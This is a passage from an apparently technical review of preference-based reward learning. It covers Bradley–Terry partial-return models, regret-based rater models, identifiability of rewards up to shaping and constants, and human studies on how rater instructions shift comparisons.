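Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks, such as running and balancing a pole, and on seven Atari video games, without giving them access to the task's true reward. A rater watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better, that they were tied, or that she couldn't tell. Christiano and colleagues dropped the "can't tell" answers. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* argues that these answers are informative, since a rater may be unable to choose between a fast drive and a safe one.

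While the agent practised, a program cut new pairs of clips from its behaviour, sent them to raters, and kept refitting a reward model to the answers. The agent learned from the rewards that this model predicted. The score of a clip with L steps is the sum of its predicted rewards r̂:

u = r̂(s₀,a₀) + r̂(s₁,a₁) + … + r̂(s_{L−1},a_{L−1}).

There is no discounting, so it makes no difference when in the clip something good happens. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into a probability P that the rater prefers the first clip. The program then looks for the r̂ that minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum over all comparisons of

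−μ₁ log P − μ₂ log(1 − P).

Here μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the rater chose the first clip, the reverse if she chose the second, and both are ½ for a tie. A choice adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gave the chosen clip a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gave that clip a probability of 0.1.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.05 + 0.9P. Without this assumption, one careless answer about two very different clips could have a large effect on the fit. They also rescaled the learned rewards to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari.

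Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, which added up to between 30 minutes and five hours per task. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. To see how much human error mattered, Christiano and colleagues also trained agents on answers from a synthetic rater, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. On most robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient.

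The Atari results, with 5,500 human comparisons per game, were more mixed. Agents learned substantially in most games, but in Qbert the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level. The method also worked for behaviour that had no existing reward function. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a one-legged robot could do repeated backflips, landing upright each time.

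### What the comparisons identify

Suppose raters do judge by partial return. With unlimited answers, the log odds for each pair of clips give the exact difference between their total rewards. In the corridor and room example, a three-step clip of waiting in the corridor totals 0 and a three-step clip of staying in the room totals 3, so each step of staying earns 1 more than a step of waiting. A clip that goes through the door and then stays for two steps totals −1 + 1 + 1 = 1. That is 2 less than staying in the room throughout, so going through the door earns 2 less than a step of staying. A clip that leaves the room and then waits in the corridor for two steps totals 0, the same as waiting throughout, so leaving earns the same as waiting. These comparisons determine all four rewards except for a constant added to all of them.

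The clips start in different states, which helps identification because it supplies the comparisons across states that were missing from Harold Zurcher's decisions. Christiano and colleagues regarded the different starting points as a complication for interpreting the answers. Earlier work had assumed that the experimenter could reset the system to any state, which was impossible in their tasks.

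They also make most potential shaping visible. Suppose someone adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every step, without discounting. Within a clip the intermediate terms cancel, so the clip's score changes by

Φ(end) − Φ(start).

If Φ is 0 in the corridor and 10 in the room, shaping raises the reward for going through the door from −1 to 9. A rater with the original reward would choose this step over waiting 27% of the time, and one with the shaped reward would choose it almost always. Shaping leaves the choice probabilities for two clips unchanged only if it changes both scores by the same amount, as it does when the clips share a start and an end. For example, "wait, then go through the door" and "go through the door, then stay" both lead from the corridor to the room. Their original scores are −1 and 0 and their shaped scores are 9 and 10, so the difference is 1 in both cases.

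When the discount factor γ is below 1, shaping also changes a clip's score by −(1 − γ) times the sum of Φ over the states the agent enters. With γ = 0.9 and the same Φ, the reward for a step spent in the room falls from 1 to 0, even though the agent starts and ends the step in the same place. This shaped reward is therefore inconsistent with a rater who prefers staying in the room to waiting in the corridor 73% of the time.

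The length of the clips can matter too. If an agent had to alternate between two rooms, every two-step clip would end where it began. Undiscounted shaping would then leave the scores of these clips unchanged, no matter how many pairs the raters saw. One-step clips would avoid this problem because they end in a different room from the one they start in.

### Why the free constant matters

Adding a constant c to the reward of every step adds cL to the score of every clip with L steps. If the clips are equally long, the additions cancel and no comparison can reveal c. Christiano and colleagues gave this as a reason for setting the mean reward to zero.

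The constant does not change the best policy if all episodes last equally long, because every policy gains the same amount. The same is true if episodes never end and the agent discounts later rewards, as with the constant potential earlier. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers infer travellers' preferences, describes constant shifts as harmless only under a fixed horizon or some other control on episode length.

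However, the constant can reverse the objective if the agent can end an episode early. Suppose a robot should leave a building as quickly as possible. It is five steps from the exit, and the episode ends when it gets out or after 100 steps. Each step gives a reward of −1, or −11 if the robot collides with something. Early in training the robot collides on 10% of its steps, so the mean reward is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−11) = −2. The program adds 2 to every reward to make the mean zero.

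| Reward function | Ordinary step | Total for leaving in 5 steps | Total for wandering 100 steps without collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | −5 | −100 |
| True reward + 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True reward + 2 (mean zero) | 1 | 5 | 100 |

All three reward functions imply the same answer for every pair of equally long clips. The robot should hurry out under the true reward, but stay inside and avoid collisions after the rescaling. Dividing by the standard deviation, 3 in this example, would shrink the totals without changing their order. Knox and colleagues report that the problem of the free constant was pronounced in their own experiments, and that learning by partial return performed extremely badly in their episodic grid worlds until they added a stopgap.

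The 2017 agents didn't face this problem because Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings. A robot that fell over carried on with a penalty in its true reward, and the Atari agents received no signal when they lost a life. Christiano and colleagues said they did this to stop the endings from giving away information about the task. Knox and colleagues suggest that fixed-length episodes may be common partly because the partial-return rule works poorly when lengths vary.

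Clips of different lengths could in principle reveal the constant. A two-step clip of ordinary walking totals −2 and a one-step clip totals −1, so a partial-return rater prefers the shorter one 73% of the time. But a rater might instead judge the behaviour's average quality and be indifferent. The analyst would then conclude that an ordinary step has a reward of 0, and the robot would have no reason to leave.

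### Noisy and noiseless comparisons

Skalse and colleagues work out exactly what such comparisons leave undetermined when raters judge by discounted partial return and the analyst knows the discount factor and the noise level. The results depend on whether raters are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, or noiseless and always pick the option with the higher return. They also depend on whether raters compare clips or whole trajectories, which begin in one of the environment's starting states and continue forever.

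| Comparisons | What remains undetermined | Always enough to find the best policy in the original environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy, clips of any length | Rewards of transitions that cannot happen | Yes |
| Noisy, whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state; rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noiseless, clips of any length | At least the scale of the rewards; in some environments, everything except their order and which are zero | No |
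| Noiseless, whole trajectories | At least the scale, shaping as above and rewards of unreachable transitions | No |
| Noiseless, lotteries over whole trajectories | The scale, shaping as above and rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes |

Noisy comparisons of clips determine even the constant, because Skalse and colleagues allow a clip with no steps. This empty clip scores zero, so comparing it with a one-step clip gives the reward of that step. It's unclear how a real rater would judge an empty clip, and the 2017 experiments had none. But if the result applies, a developer can reuse the reward with another discount factor or in a new environment with the same transitions. The reward still doesn't cover new transitions, such as a push at the jammed door that leaves the agent in the corridor.

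Comparisons of whole trajectories reveal less about the reward than comparisons of clips. Shaping changes the return of an infinite trajectory by −Φ(start), which cancels when both trajectories have the same starting potential. If all trajectories begin in the corridor, the shaped reward with Φ = (0, 10) implies the same answers as the original reward. The comparisons are then no better than the agent's own logit choices for determining whether it enjoys the room. They are enough to train an agent in the original building, but not one with a different discount factor.

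A rater who sometimes makes mistakes provides more information than one who never does, just as a logit agent reveals more than one that always takes the best action. Suppose the reward for going through the door is either −1 or −10. When comparing one-step clips, a rater who makes no mistakes prefers waiting to this step in both cases. But the best policy is to go through the door only in the first case, where doing so and then staying in the room is worth −1 + 9 = 8, compared with −10 + 9 = −1 in the second. A noisy rater would choose this step over waiting 27% of the time in the first case but only about once in 22,000 comparisons in the second.

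Lotteries are another way to learn the size of a reward. If a rater chooses between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble between a better and a worse one, we can infer from her answers how large the gaps between the rewards are, even if she never makes a mistake.

Inferring the size of rewards from mistakes depends heavily on the assumed form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress. Inferring only the order of the options requires much weaker assumptions. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020) study people who choose between two options and sometimes choose the worse one. Under fairly general conditions, an analyst with enough data can recover these people's preference ordering without knowing the error probabilities, as long as people choose the better option more than half the time.

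The choice of noise model, such as whether to include the 10% allowance for random answers, affects the size of the estimated rewards. If raters prefer one clip 90% of the time, the score difference is 2.2 under the plain Bradley–Terry formula and 2.8 with the allowance. If they prefer it 60% of the time, the differences are 0.41 and 0.45. The allowance increases large differences proportionally more than small ones, so it can affect decisions that trade a large loss against many small gains.

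### Assumptions about the raters

As in any logit model, the fitted rewards are in units of the rater's noise. Christiano and colleagues discard this scale when they fix the rewards' standard deviation. The scale doesn't affect which policy has the highest reward, but the agents also received the entropy bonus described earlier, so the chosen scale affects how much reward an agent will give up for more varied behaviour.

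Noise that varies between clips is a more serious problem. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert were confusing, which may explain the failure in that game. Confused raters' choices split closer to 50:50, and a model that assumes equal noise everywhere will assign the clips nearly equal summed rewards.

The model also treats all the answers as coming from one rater, although several contractors could work on the same run. Christiano and colleagues mention inconsistency between contractors as a possible reason why human answers did worse than synthetic ones. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each rater a trust weight that multiplies the difference in reward, with a negative weight for someone who tends to pick the worse option. It proves that comparisons cannot determine the overall sign of the reward and weights. If two raters disagree about every pair, a reward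 with a positive weight for the first rater and a negative weight for the second fits exactly as well as the opposite reward with the opposite weights. In that method, the reward model's initialization determines which solution training reaches.

Adding up rewards is also an assumption. A clip with rewards of −2 and 0 has the same total as one with −1 and −1, but a rater who judges clips by their worst moment would prefer the second. For one robot arm that had to keep its tip near a target, raters were instructed that being near for a while and then far was worse than staying at an intermediate distance. A sum can represent this rule if the penalty grows faster than the distance. If the penalty is the squared distance, one step at distance 0 and one at distance 2 have a total penalty of 4, while two steps at distance 1 have a total penalty of 2. No sum of rewards for single steps could represent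 the worst-moment rule in general.

Finally, scoring a clip by its partial return assumes that raters ignore what would happen after it ends. The instructions encouraged this by telling raters to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only events they saw. Atari raters were also told to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, including how many lives it had left. Raters who followed these instructions would judge a clip of a ship about to be hit as no worse than a clip of a safe one.

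### Signs that raters look ahead

With 1,400 synthetic answers, the robots did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may have been easier to learn from because it gave positive values to behaviour that usually leads to high reward later. The synthetic rater compared only the true rewards inside each clip, so any resemblance to a value function must have come from how the reward model generalized from the answers. Noiseless answers also leave the sizes of the rewards partly undetermined, so the learned reward can deviate more from the true reward.

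The results with human raters are better evidence. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it seldom receives reward. The raters tended to reward any progress towards passing cars, and the agent trained on their answers did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the true reward. Human answers also worked better than synthetic ones for Ant, a four-legged robot, but there the instructions had told raters to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

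Enduro is therefore the clearer sign that the partial-return model may be wrong, though it isn't conclusive. The raters may have looked ahead to when the car would pass, or regarded getting closer as good in itself. Either way, the fitted model would assign reward to the approach.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

The partial-return rule is still common. *PrefMoE* (2026), *UBP2* (2026) and *PrefO2O* (2026) all score a segment by the undiscounted sum of its predicted rewards and put the difference between two segments' sums into the Bradley–Terry formula. *PrefMoE* introduces the formula simply as following prior work.

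Other recent papers avoid the Bradley–Terry model. *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robots, uses a single network that takes both videos as input and predicts which one better follows an instruction. In the paper's tests, this raised the rank correlation for videos from 0.325 with Bradley–Terry to 0.655. The purpose was to let the network compare details across the videos, not to describe human judgement more accurately.

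Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object to the partial-return rule, although they note that most of the literature still assumes it. They argue that a rater would prefer a clip of an agent approaching its goal to a clip of one moving away, even if the average distance to the goal is the same in both. Their rule therefore adds a forecast of the reward the agent will receive after the clip.

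*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories instead of clips, partly because simulated answers based on partial return do not match human judgements of clips. For whole trajectories, partial return and regret imply the same preference if both trajectories start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance.

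## Comparisons scored by regret: a grid-world study with human raters

The partial-return rule assumes that raters ignore how a segment began and where it is heading. Knox and colleagues tested that assumption by asking people to compare short trips of a delivery van on a map, and found that regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did. If raters do judge by regret, their comparisons reveal advantages, which are enough to identify the best actions but leave much of the reward undetermined.

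### How regret scores a segment

Knox and colleagues mostly consider tasks that end, such as reaching a destination, and do not discount later rewards. When every action has a certain outcome, the regret of a segment is

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end)).

V(start) is the most reward the agent could have earned from the segment's first state. The sum in brackets is the most it can earn in total given its actions in the segment, so the difference is the reward lost to mistakes in the segment. This difference equals minus the sum of the advantages, because the values of the states in between cancel.

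Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, so a partial-return rater has no preference. The steps towards the goal have zero regret, while the steps away have a regret of 4, because the agent has taken two steps and needs two more to return to its starting point. A regret rater prefers the steps towards the goal with probability 0.98.

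The formula also gives the regret for the two cars near a brick wall. Suppose a crash has a reward of −50, a scrape has a reward of −1, and a car out of danger has a value of 0. The first car starts out of danger and ends where a crash is unavoidable, so its ending value is −50. Its partial return is 0, but its regret is 0 − (0 − 50) = 50. The second car starts where a scrape is unavoidable, so its starting value is −1. It scrapes the wall and ends out of danger, so its partial return is −1 and its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0. A partial-return rater prefers the first car 73% of the time, and a regret rater practically never does.

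When outcomes depend on chance, this formula can penalize a good decision for bad luck. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better choice. But the formula assigns a lost gamble a regret of 0.5 − (−10) = 10.5 and the safe option a regret of only 0.5.

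Knox and colleagues therefore add a correction for luck at each step, equal to the amount by which the outcome beat its expected value. The regret of a step is then V(s) − Q(s,a), the negative of the advantage. The gamble now has zero regret whether it wins or loses, and the safe option still has a regret of 0.5. They use this corrected version as their general definition, and the correction is what makes regret a measure of how good the decisions were.

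### What unlimited comparisons identify

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons from a rater who compares segments by regret identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the rater's own. The proof assumes that the data cover every pair of segments of some fixed length.

1. A segment has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal, and no segment can have less.
2. Segments made up only of optimal actions therefore tie for first place in the rater's ranking.
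3. Any reward function that fits all her answers implies the same ranking, and so the same segments in first place.
4. Those segments contain every optimal action in every state, and the optimal policies are the ones that use only these actions.

In the corridor and room example, going through the door and staying in the room tie for first place among one-step segments. Waiting in the corridor and leaving the room rank lower. The analyst can identify the best policy from this ranking without knowing how much the agent enjoys the room.

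The proof holds without the logistic formula, as long as the rater chooses the segment with less regret more than half the time and splits her answers evenly when two segments have equal regret. It also holds if she never makes a mistake. Knox and colleagues give three settings in which the same guarantee fails for partial return.

The first is a rater who makes no mistakes. In the gamble above, a partial-return rater prefers winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing, whether the prize is 11 or 9. But the gamble is the better choice only if the prize is 11, so we cannot tell from her answers which action is optimal. A regret rater prefers the gamble, won or lost, when the prize is 11, and the safe option when it is 9.

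This happens because a regret rater weighs both possible outcomes of the gamble together against the safe option. In effect, each of her answers is a choice between lotteries. Skalse and colleagues had to add this kind of data to noiseless partial-return comparisons to identify the best policy.

The same failure can occur without chance, as in the earlier example of a door that costs either 1 or 10 to go through.

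In the second setting, the agent's actions affect when the task ends. As with the robot that should leave the building, adding a constant to every step's reward can reverse the best policy without affecting partial-return comparisons of equally long segments. A regret rater's answers would change, however. If the reward for each step were 1 instead of −1, she would stop preferring steps towards the goal, because they would be mistakes.

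The third is a data set of one-step segments, the usual format for comparing chatbot responses. A partial-return rater judges each segment by a single reward, so her answers contain no information about the discount factor γ. In the corridor example, the best policy is to go through the door when γ is 0.9 and to wait when γ is 0.4, but she prefers waiting 73% of the time in both cases. A regret rater prefers waiting 31% of the time when γ is 0.9 and 58% of the time when γ is 0.4.

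Knox and colleagues also compared the rules on synthetic answers in 100 randomly generated grid worlds. Each rule generated answers, and a program that assumed the same rule learned a reward from them. With 30 comparisons, the resulting policy was near-optimal in 83 worlds under regret and 73 under partial return. With 3,000 comparisons, the figures were 96 and 91. The gap was wider in some worlds with random outcomes. When a risky cell gave a reward of 1,000 or −50 with equal probability and a safe one gave 50, the policy was near-optimal in all ten worlds under regret and in none under partial return.

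### Known advantages, unknown reward

The theorem defines identification by the set of optimal policies. Under the logistic formula, a regret rater's choices reveal more, because the log odds give the exact difference between any two advantages. Such differences normally leave a constant undetermined, but the best action in each state has an advantage of zero by definition. The analyst can therefore shift the whole table until its highest entry is zero, without an anchor action or other outside normalization. If the highest entry in another state is then not zero, the rater does not judge by regret.

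The reward is still known only up to potential shaping, with one free number per state, as it was for Harold Zurcher's choices. One-step comparisons also don't determine the discount factor. If the reward is the table of advantages, every state has a value of zero, so the advantages are the same for any γ. This is consistent with the theorem, because every combination of reward and discount factor that fits the answers has the same optimal policies. But these combinations may have different optimal policies once the environment changes.

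### The delivery study

For the human study, Knox and colleagues built a 10-by-10 grid on which a van moves one cell at a time. Each move subtracts 1 point on an ordinary road and 2 on brick. Entering a cell with a coin adds 1 point, and entering one with a roadblock subtracts 1. The trip ends when the van reaches the destination, which adds 50 points, or hits a sheep, which subtracts 50. Moves are deterministic. The researchers meant bad driving to be easy to spot, but the best route was hard to work out from most cells.

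Participants from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk learned the rewards as dollar amounts and drove the van on practice maps. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, usually three moves long, and could answer left, right, same or can't tell. Knox and colleagues discarded the "can't tell" answers. They also excluded 58 of the 143 participants for low scores on a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring a segment in which the van hit a sheep, which left 50 people and 1,812 preferences. The second exclusion probably did not favour either rule, because hitting a sheep loses 50 points within the segment and so counts against that segment under both.

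The researchers could compute each segment's partial return and regret from the rewards they had taught the raters. They tested each rule with tenfold cross-validation, fitting only its noise level. They also fitted a more flexible rule with separate weights for the starting value, the partial return and the final value.

| Rule | Weight on starting value | Weight on partial return | Weight on final value | Loss on held-out choices |
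|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | – | – | – | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.620 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.573 |
| Freely fitted weights | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.548 |

(The loss is the average cross-entropy, and lower is better. The fitted weights are scaled so that the largest is 1.)

Regret predicted better than partial return, but neither predicted individual choices well. A loss of 0.573 is equivalent to giving every recorded choice a probability of 56%, compared with 54% for partial return. The data were hard to predict because Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the rules disagree, and because an answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.693 under any model. Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done, did not improve any of the fits.

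The fitted weights are more informative than the losses. People gave a segment's final value almost as much weight as the rewards inside it, which is strong evidence that they did not judge by partial return alone. They gave the starting value only about half the weight that regret requires, which puts them about midway between regret and a rule that adds final value to partial return but ignores starting value. In a second analysis, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment whose state value had risen more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

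The study cannot show whether people judge decisions or outcomes, because each move has only one possible outcome. A good decision therefore always leads to the best available result, and the two versions of regret are identical. The evidence shows that the raters looked beyond the rewards in the segment, but not how they would have judged a lucky gamble.

### Learning a reward from the human answers

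Learning a reward under the regret rule requires computing the value of the best policy for every trial reward. Rust's program for the bus data did this by recomputing the best policy for each set of trial costs. Knox and colleagues instead approximated it by computing 70 policies in advance and recording how often each one would encounter features such as coins or brick roads. For any trial reward, their program could then quickly score all 70 policies from each state and use the best score as the state's value. They left out any policy that was optimal under the true reward, to avoid making the task too easy.

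They measured performance by average return, scaled so that random driving scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. In the first stage of data collection, which produced 1,437 preferences, the regret rule led to a policy that scored 0.999, while the partial-return rule led to one that scored −12.7, far worse than random driving.

This failure is little evidence about how people judge segments. In the first-stage pairs, both segments had the same number of moves before any ending, so partial return could not determine whether an extra move was good or bad. Knox and colleagues then collected more pairs, including some in which one trip ended earlier. They treated the shorter trip as continuing with steps worth 0 after its end, which fixes the constant. When they removed only these early-ending pairs from the full data set, the score was again −12.7.

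The fix assumes that raters value the time after the ending at 0. If finishing a delivery frees the van for another paid trip, a rater may value that time at more than 0, which would make the fitted constant wrong. Knox and colleagues call the method imperfect for this reason.

With the full data set, both rules reliably led to near-optimal policies when given about 180 or more preferences, although regret usually scored slightly higher. With about 90 or fewer, regret led to near-optimal policies more often. Regret's main advantage in this study was therefore that it needed fewer preferences and did not depend on including trips of different lengths.

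Knox and colleagues found that the learned rewards also worked on 100 new maps where roads, coins and other features had the same rewards as before. The two rules did about equally well at four of the seven data sizes, and regret did better at the other three. With about 90 or 360 preferences, partial return failed to produce a near-optimal policy roughly twice as often as regret did.

Regret identifies a reward only up to shaping, yet the regret-based rewards transferred, probably because Knox and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of six features. Shaping could add a different number for each cell of the map, but most such additions cannot be written as a sum of the same six features, so the assumption rules them out. It serves the same purpose as Rust's assumption about the shape of Zurcher's cost function, and it is just as important that it be correct. An unrestricted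 table of rewards would have fitted the answers equally well but might have failed on a new map.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

Most programs that learn from comparisons still assume that raters judge by partial return. Such a program fits a number to each step so that the sums explain the raters' answers. If the raters actually judge by regret, those numbers approximate advantages. In their second paper, Knox and colleagues ask what happens when developers then train an agent with these numbers as its reward.

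Exact advantages are a shaped version of the true reward, so they lead to the same optimal policies in the original environment. No step earns more than 0, and every state offers an action that earns exactly 0, so always taking those actions maximizes return for any discount factor. This argument requires the maximum to be zero in every state, so it does not apply if a developer mistakes a value function for a reward.

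Learned advantages can even make training easier, because the agent no longer has to wait for the effects of its actions. In 100 grid worlds, Knox and colleagues trained agents by trial and error, some on the true reward and others on advantages learned from 100,000 synthetic comparisons. The agents trained on learned advantages needed less experience to reach good policies than those trained on the true reward, and agents trained on the exact advantages needed the least.

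The problem arises when the highest number learned for a state is not zero. A program that assumes partial return does not force this maximum to be zero, and adding a constant to all the numbers does not change how well they fit comparisons between segments of equal length. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. A step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, and bumping into a wall, which wastes one step, has an advantage of −1. If the program's numbers are all 1.2 too high, each bump gives a reward of 0.2, so an agent that maximizes its total reward without discounting will bump into the wall forever.

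An agent that takes the action with the highest number in its current state would still walk to the goal, because 1.2 is more than 0.2. Knox and colleagues call this acting greedily on the advantages, and a constant error cannot affect it.

More generally, an agent that treats the numbers as rewards will never finish the task if some loop back to where it started has a positive total. If every loop has a negative total, it will finish even when it ought to continue. To test this explanation, Knox and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, with different amounts of data, segment lengths and noise. The agents performed differently in only 75 runs, and Knox and colleagues had correctly predicted the better agent in 73 of them. In the other two, both agents were near-optimal.

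Padding the segments with zero-reward steps after the task ends also helps, because it moves the highest number in each state closer to 0. In the published version of the paper, Knox and colleagues state that treating advantages as rewards works in tasks of varying length only with this uncommon change to the data. Even then, they find that it performs somewhat worse than acting greedily, though performance does not collapse.

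A developer could instead subtract the highest number in each state from every number in that state. In the 90 small worlds, this made the two kinds of agent perform identically. But Knox and colleagues advise against it, because it is safe only if the raters judge by regret. Suppose a partial-return rater's answers reveal the true rewards in the corridor example, which are 0 for waiting, −1 for going through the door, 1 for staying in the room and 0 for leaving it. Subtracting the maximum in each state lowers the reward for staying in the room to 0, the same as for waiting in the corridor. The agent then has no reason to go through the door, and misses a return of 8.

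These findings help explain why the partial-return rule has worked well in practice even if people do not follow it, at least while the environment stays the same.

### Changing how raters answer

If raters do not follow the rule a program assumes, developers can change the program or try to get the raters to follow the rule. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They used the delivery task again to test three ways of moving people towards a chosen rule.

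The first was to show numbers on the screen. One group saw each segment's partial return, another saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. Nobody told the participants to use the numbers. A developer couldn't show these numbers in ordinary use, because computing them requires knowing the reward.

The second trained participants to calculate either the "score so far", which is partial return, or the "biggest possible final score", which is partial return plus the final state's value. Here the biggest possible final score ranked segments in the same order as regret, because the segments being compared began in the same state and outcomes were certain. Participants practised on 18 pairs, 12 of them with feedback, and then compared segments on a different map. In a follow-up, other participants had the same training but then made their judgements in a spaceship task with new rewards.

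The third was to change only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| Intervention | People per group | Target rule | Agreement in control group | Agreement after intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | 39–43 | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
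| Numbers on screen | 39–43 | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same task | 10 | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same task | 10 | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new task | 10 | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, new task | 10 | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question wording | 9 | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question wording | 9 | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

(Agreement is the share of answers that match the target rule applied without noise.)

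Displays and training shifted answers a lot, especially towards partial return, where there was more room for change. Rewording the question shifted answers towards partial return by about ten percentage points but did not clearly shift them towards regret. The training groups also answered a different question from the control group, such as which path had the highest score so far, so the training figures include some effect of wording. The training and wording groups had only nine or ten people each, but the statistical tests treat their several hundred answers as separate observations.

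Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also reworded the question in a version of the task with tunnels that sent the van to a random location. The randomness made it possible to distinguish judgements of decisions from judgements of outcomes. Agreement with regret was 65.9% in the control group and 61.2% among people asked about decision-making, but the difference was not statistically significant. A question meant to draw attention to where the van ended up, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", did not significantly increase agreement with the outcome-based rule. By another measure, it significantly moved answers towards regret instead, so designers evidently cannot assume that a question will have the effect they intend.

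The program usually learned better policies from people who more closely followed the rule it assumed, but people trained to follow partial return were an exception. The program often failed to learn a good policy from their answers, even though they followed its rule more closely than the control group did. Raters cannot supply information that a rule leaves out, even if they follow it perfectly, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected that the data again contained too few comparisons between trips of different lengths. Adding 50 synthetic comparisons of this kind improved the results considerably.

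### Do raters recognize optimal behaviour?

The regret rule requires raters to know how good the best available action would have been. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that raters will know this less well in areas where they have little expertise. The control groups' answers give some idea of how well people do without help. When the outcome of each move was certain, their answers matched regret 56–73% of the time and partial return 49–60% of the time. In the training and wording experiments, the control groups had practised with only their score so far displayed, and their answers still agreed more with regret than with partial return.

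Even when participants could read each segment's regret on the screen, they gave a different answer about a quarter of the time, which suggests that difficulty in calculating regret is only part of the reason for the mismatch. Some of the remaining mismatch may be inattention, and some may be disagreement with the rule. Participants trained on regret reported agreeing with it more than those trained on partial return, with average ratings of 6.3 and 4.2 out of 7.

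However, regret was harder to apply in a new setting, the spaceship task. People trained on regret had more trouble concentrating and were less confident in their calculations than people trained on partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think fatigue explains why the regret training had no effect there, and suggest teaching raters to judge regret by intuition instead. The high agreement in the control group also left less room for improvement.

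All these figures come from people who had learned the rewards and passed a comprehension test. In the wording experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded 33 of 60 participants. Raters who judge a long piece of software or a medical plan may be much worse at recognizing the best available action, and a developer who does not know the true reward could not screen them the same way.

Average agreement of 70% is not enough for the identification theorem, which requires the majority to be right on every pair. If most raters overlook a shortcut, they will consistently prefer the longer route, and more answers will only strengthen the program's inference that the shortcut is a mistake. The program would then learn the raters' idea of good driving, including any false beliefs about where the roads lead.

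### Measuring preferences that training can change

If raters do not follow the assumed rule, training them to follow it is a reasonable response. No formula will describe untrained people exactly, and teaching raters a rule that suits the program may leave less error than fitting a more elaborate formula to untrained raters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their interventions change how people express their preferences and are not meant to change the underlying reward.

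In the experiments, every group learned the same reward, a list of dollar amounts, so the researchers could treat it as fixed and attribute differences between groups to the interventions. Outside the laboratory there is no such list, so if a rater's answers change after training, the developer cannot tell from the answers alone whether the rater is reporting the same wishes in a new way or has adopted some of the trainer's.

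People given the same instructions about rewards made choices that matched partial return 49% or 75% of the time, depending on what was on the screen. These results also weaken the idea that comparisons simply measure existing preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore treat human judgements as survey measurements, which depend on the questionnaire as well as the person. They cite earlier research in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm.

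The raters' answers can still be informative if the analyst knows how the question affects them. But the scoring rule depends partly on the interface, so interpreting a data set requires a record of the instructions the raters were given. This was less of a problem for Zurcher's decisions, because he had to live with the consequences and no researcher had told him how to choose.

If developers can influence the rule, they also have to choose one. Regret suits a developer who needs the best policy for the current environment and has raters who can recognize it. Partial return requires less of raters and can reveal differences in reward between states, which are needed to predict what to do after the environment changes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answer, since each contains information that the other lacks.

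## Comparisons that include the rater's forecast of the future

A regret rater has to know how good the best available action would have been, and if she is wrong about this, she passes her mistake on to the AI system. Bootstrapped return, the scoring rule that Marklund and Van Roy proposed, allows for such mistakes:

score = r(s₀,a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1},a_{T−1}) + V(s_T).

V represents what the rater expects after the final state, whether or not she is correct. The analyst estimates V and r together from her choices.

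### A forecast that may be wrong

Suppose a rater wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly, and the robot loses 1 point per step. Segment A is one step long and ends at the left edge of the grid. Segment B is two steps long and brings the robot closer to the treasure. A partial-return rater prefers A because it loses 1 point and B loses 2. In Marklund and Van Roy's account, a sensible person would prefer B, unless she believed that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

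Suppose she does believe this and is mistaken. An analyst who assumes that she judges by regret and knows the map can explain her choice of A only by inferring a large reward on the left. An analyst who assumes bootstrapped return can instead infer that she assigns a high value to the left edge but reward only to the treasure. Similarly, a rater may often prefer chess segments in which a player captures the opponent's queen, but only because she expects the capture to lead to a win.

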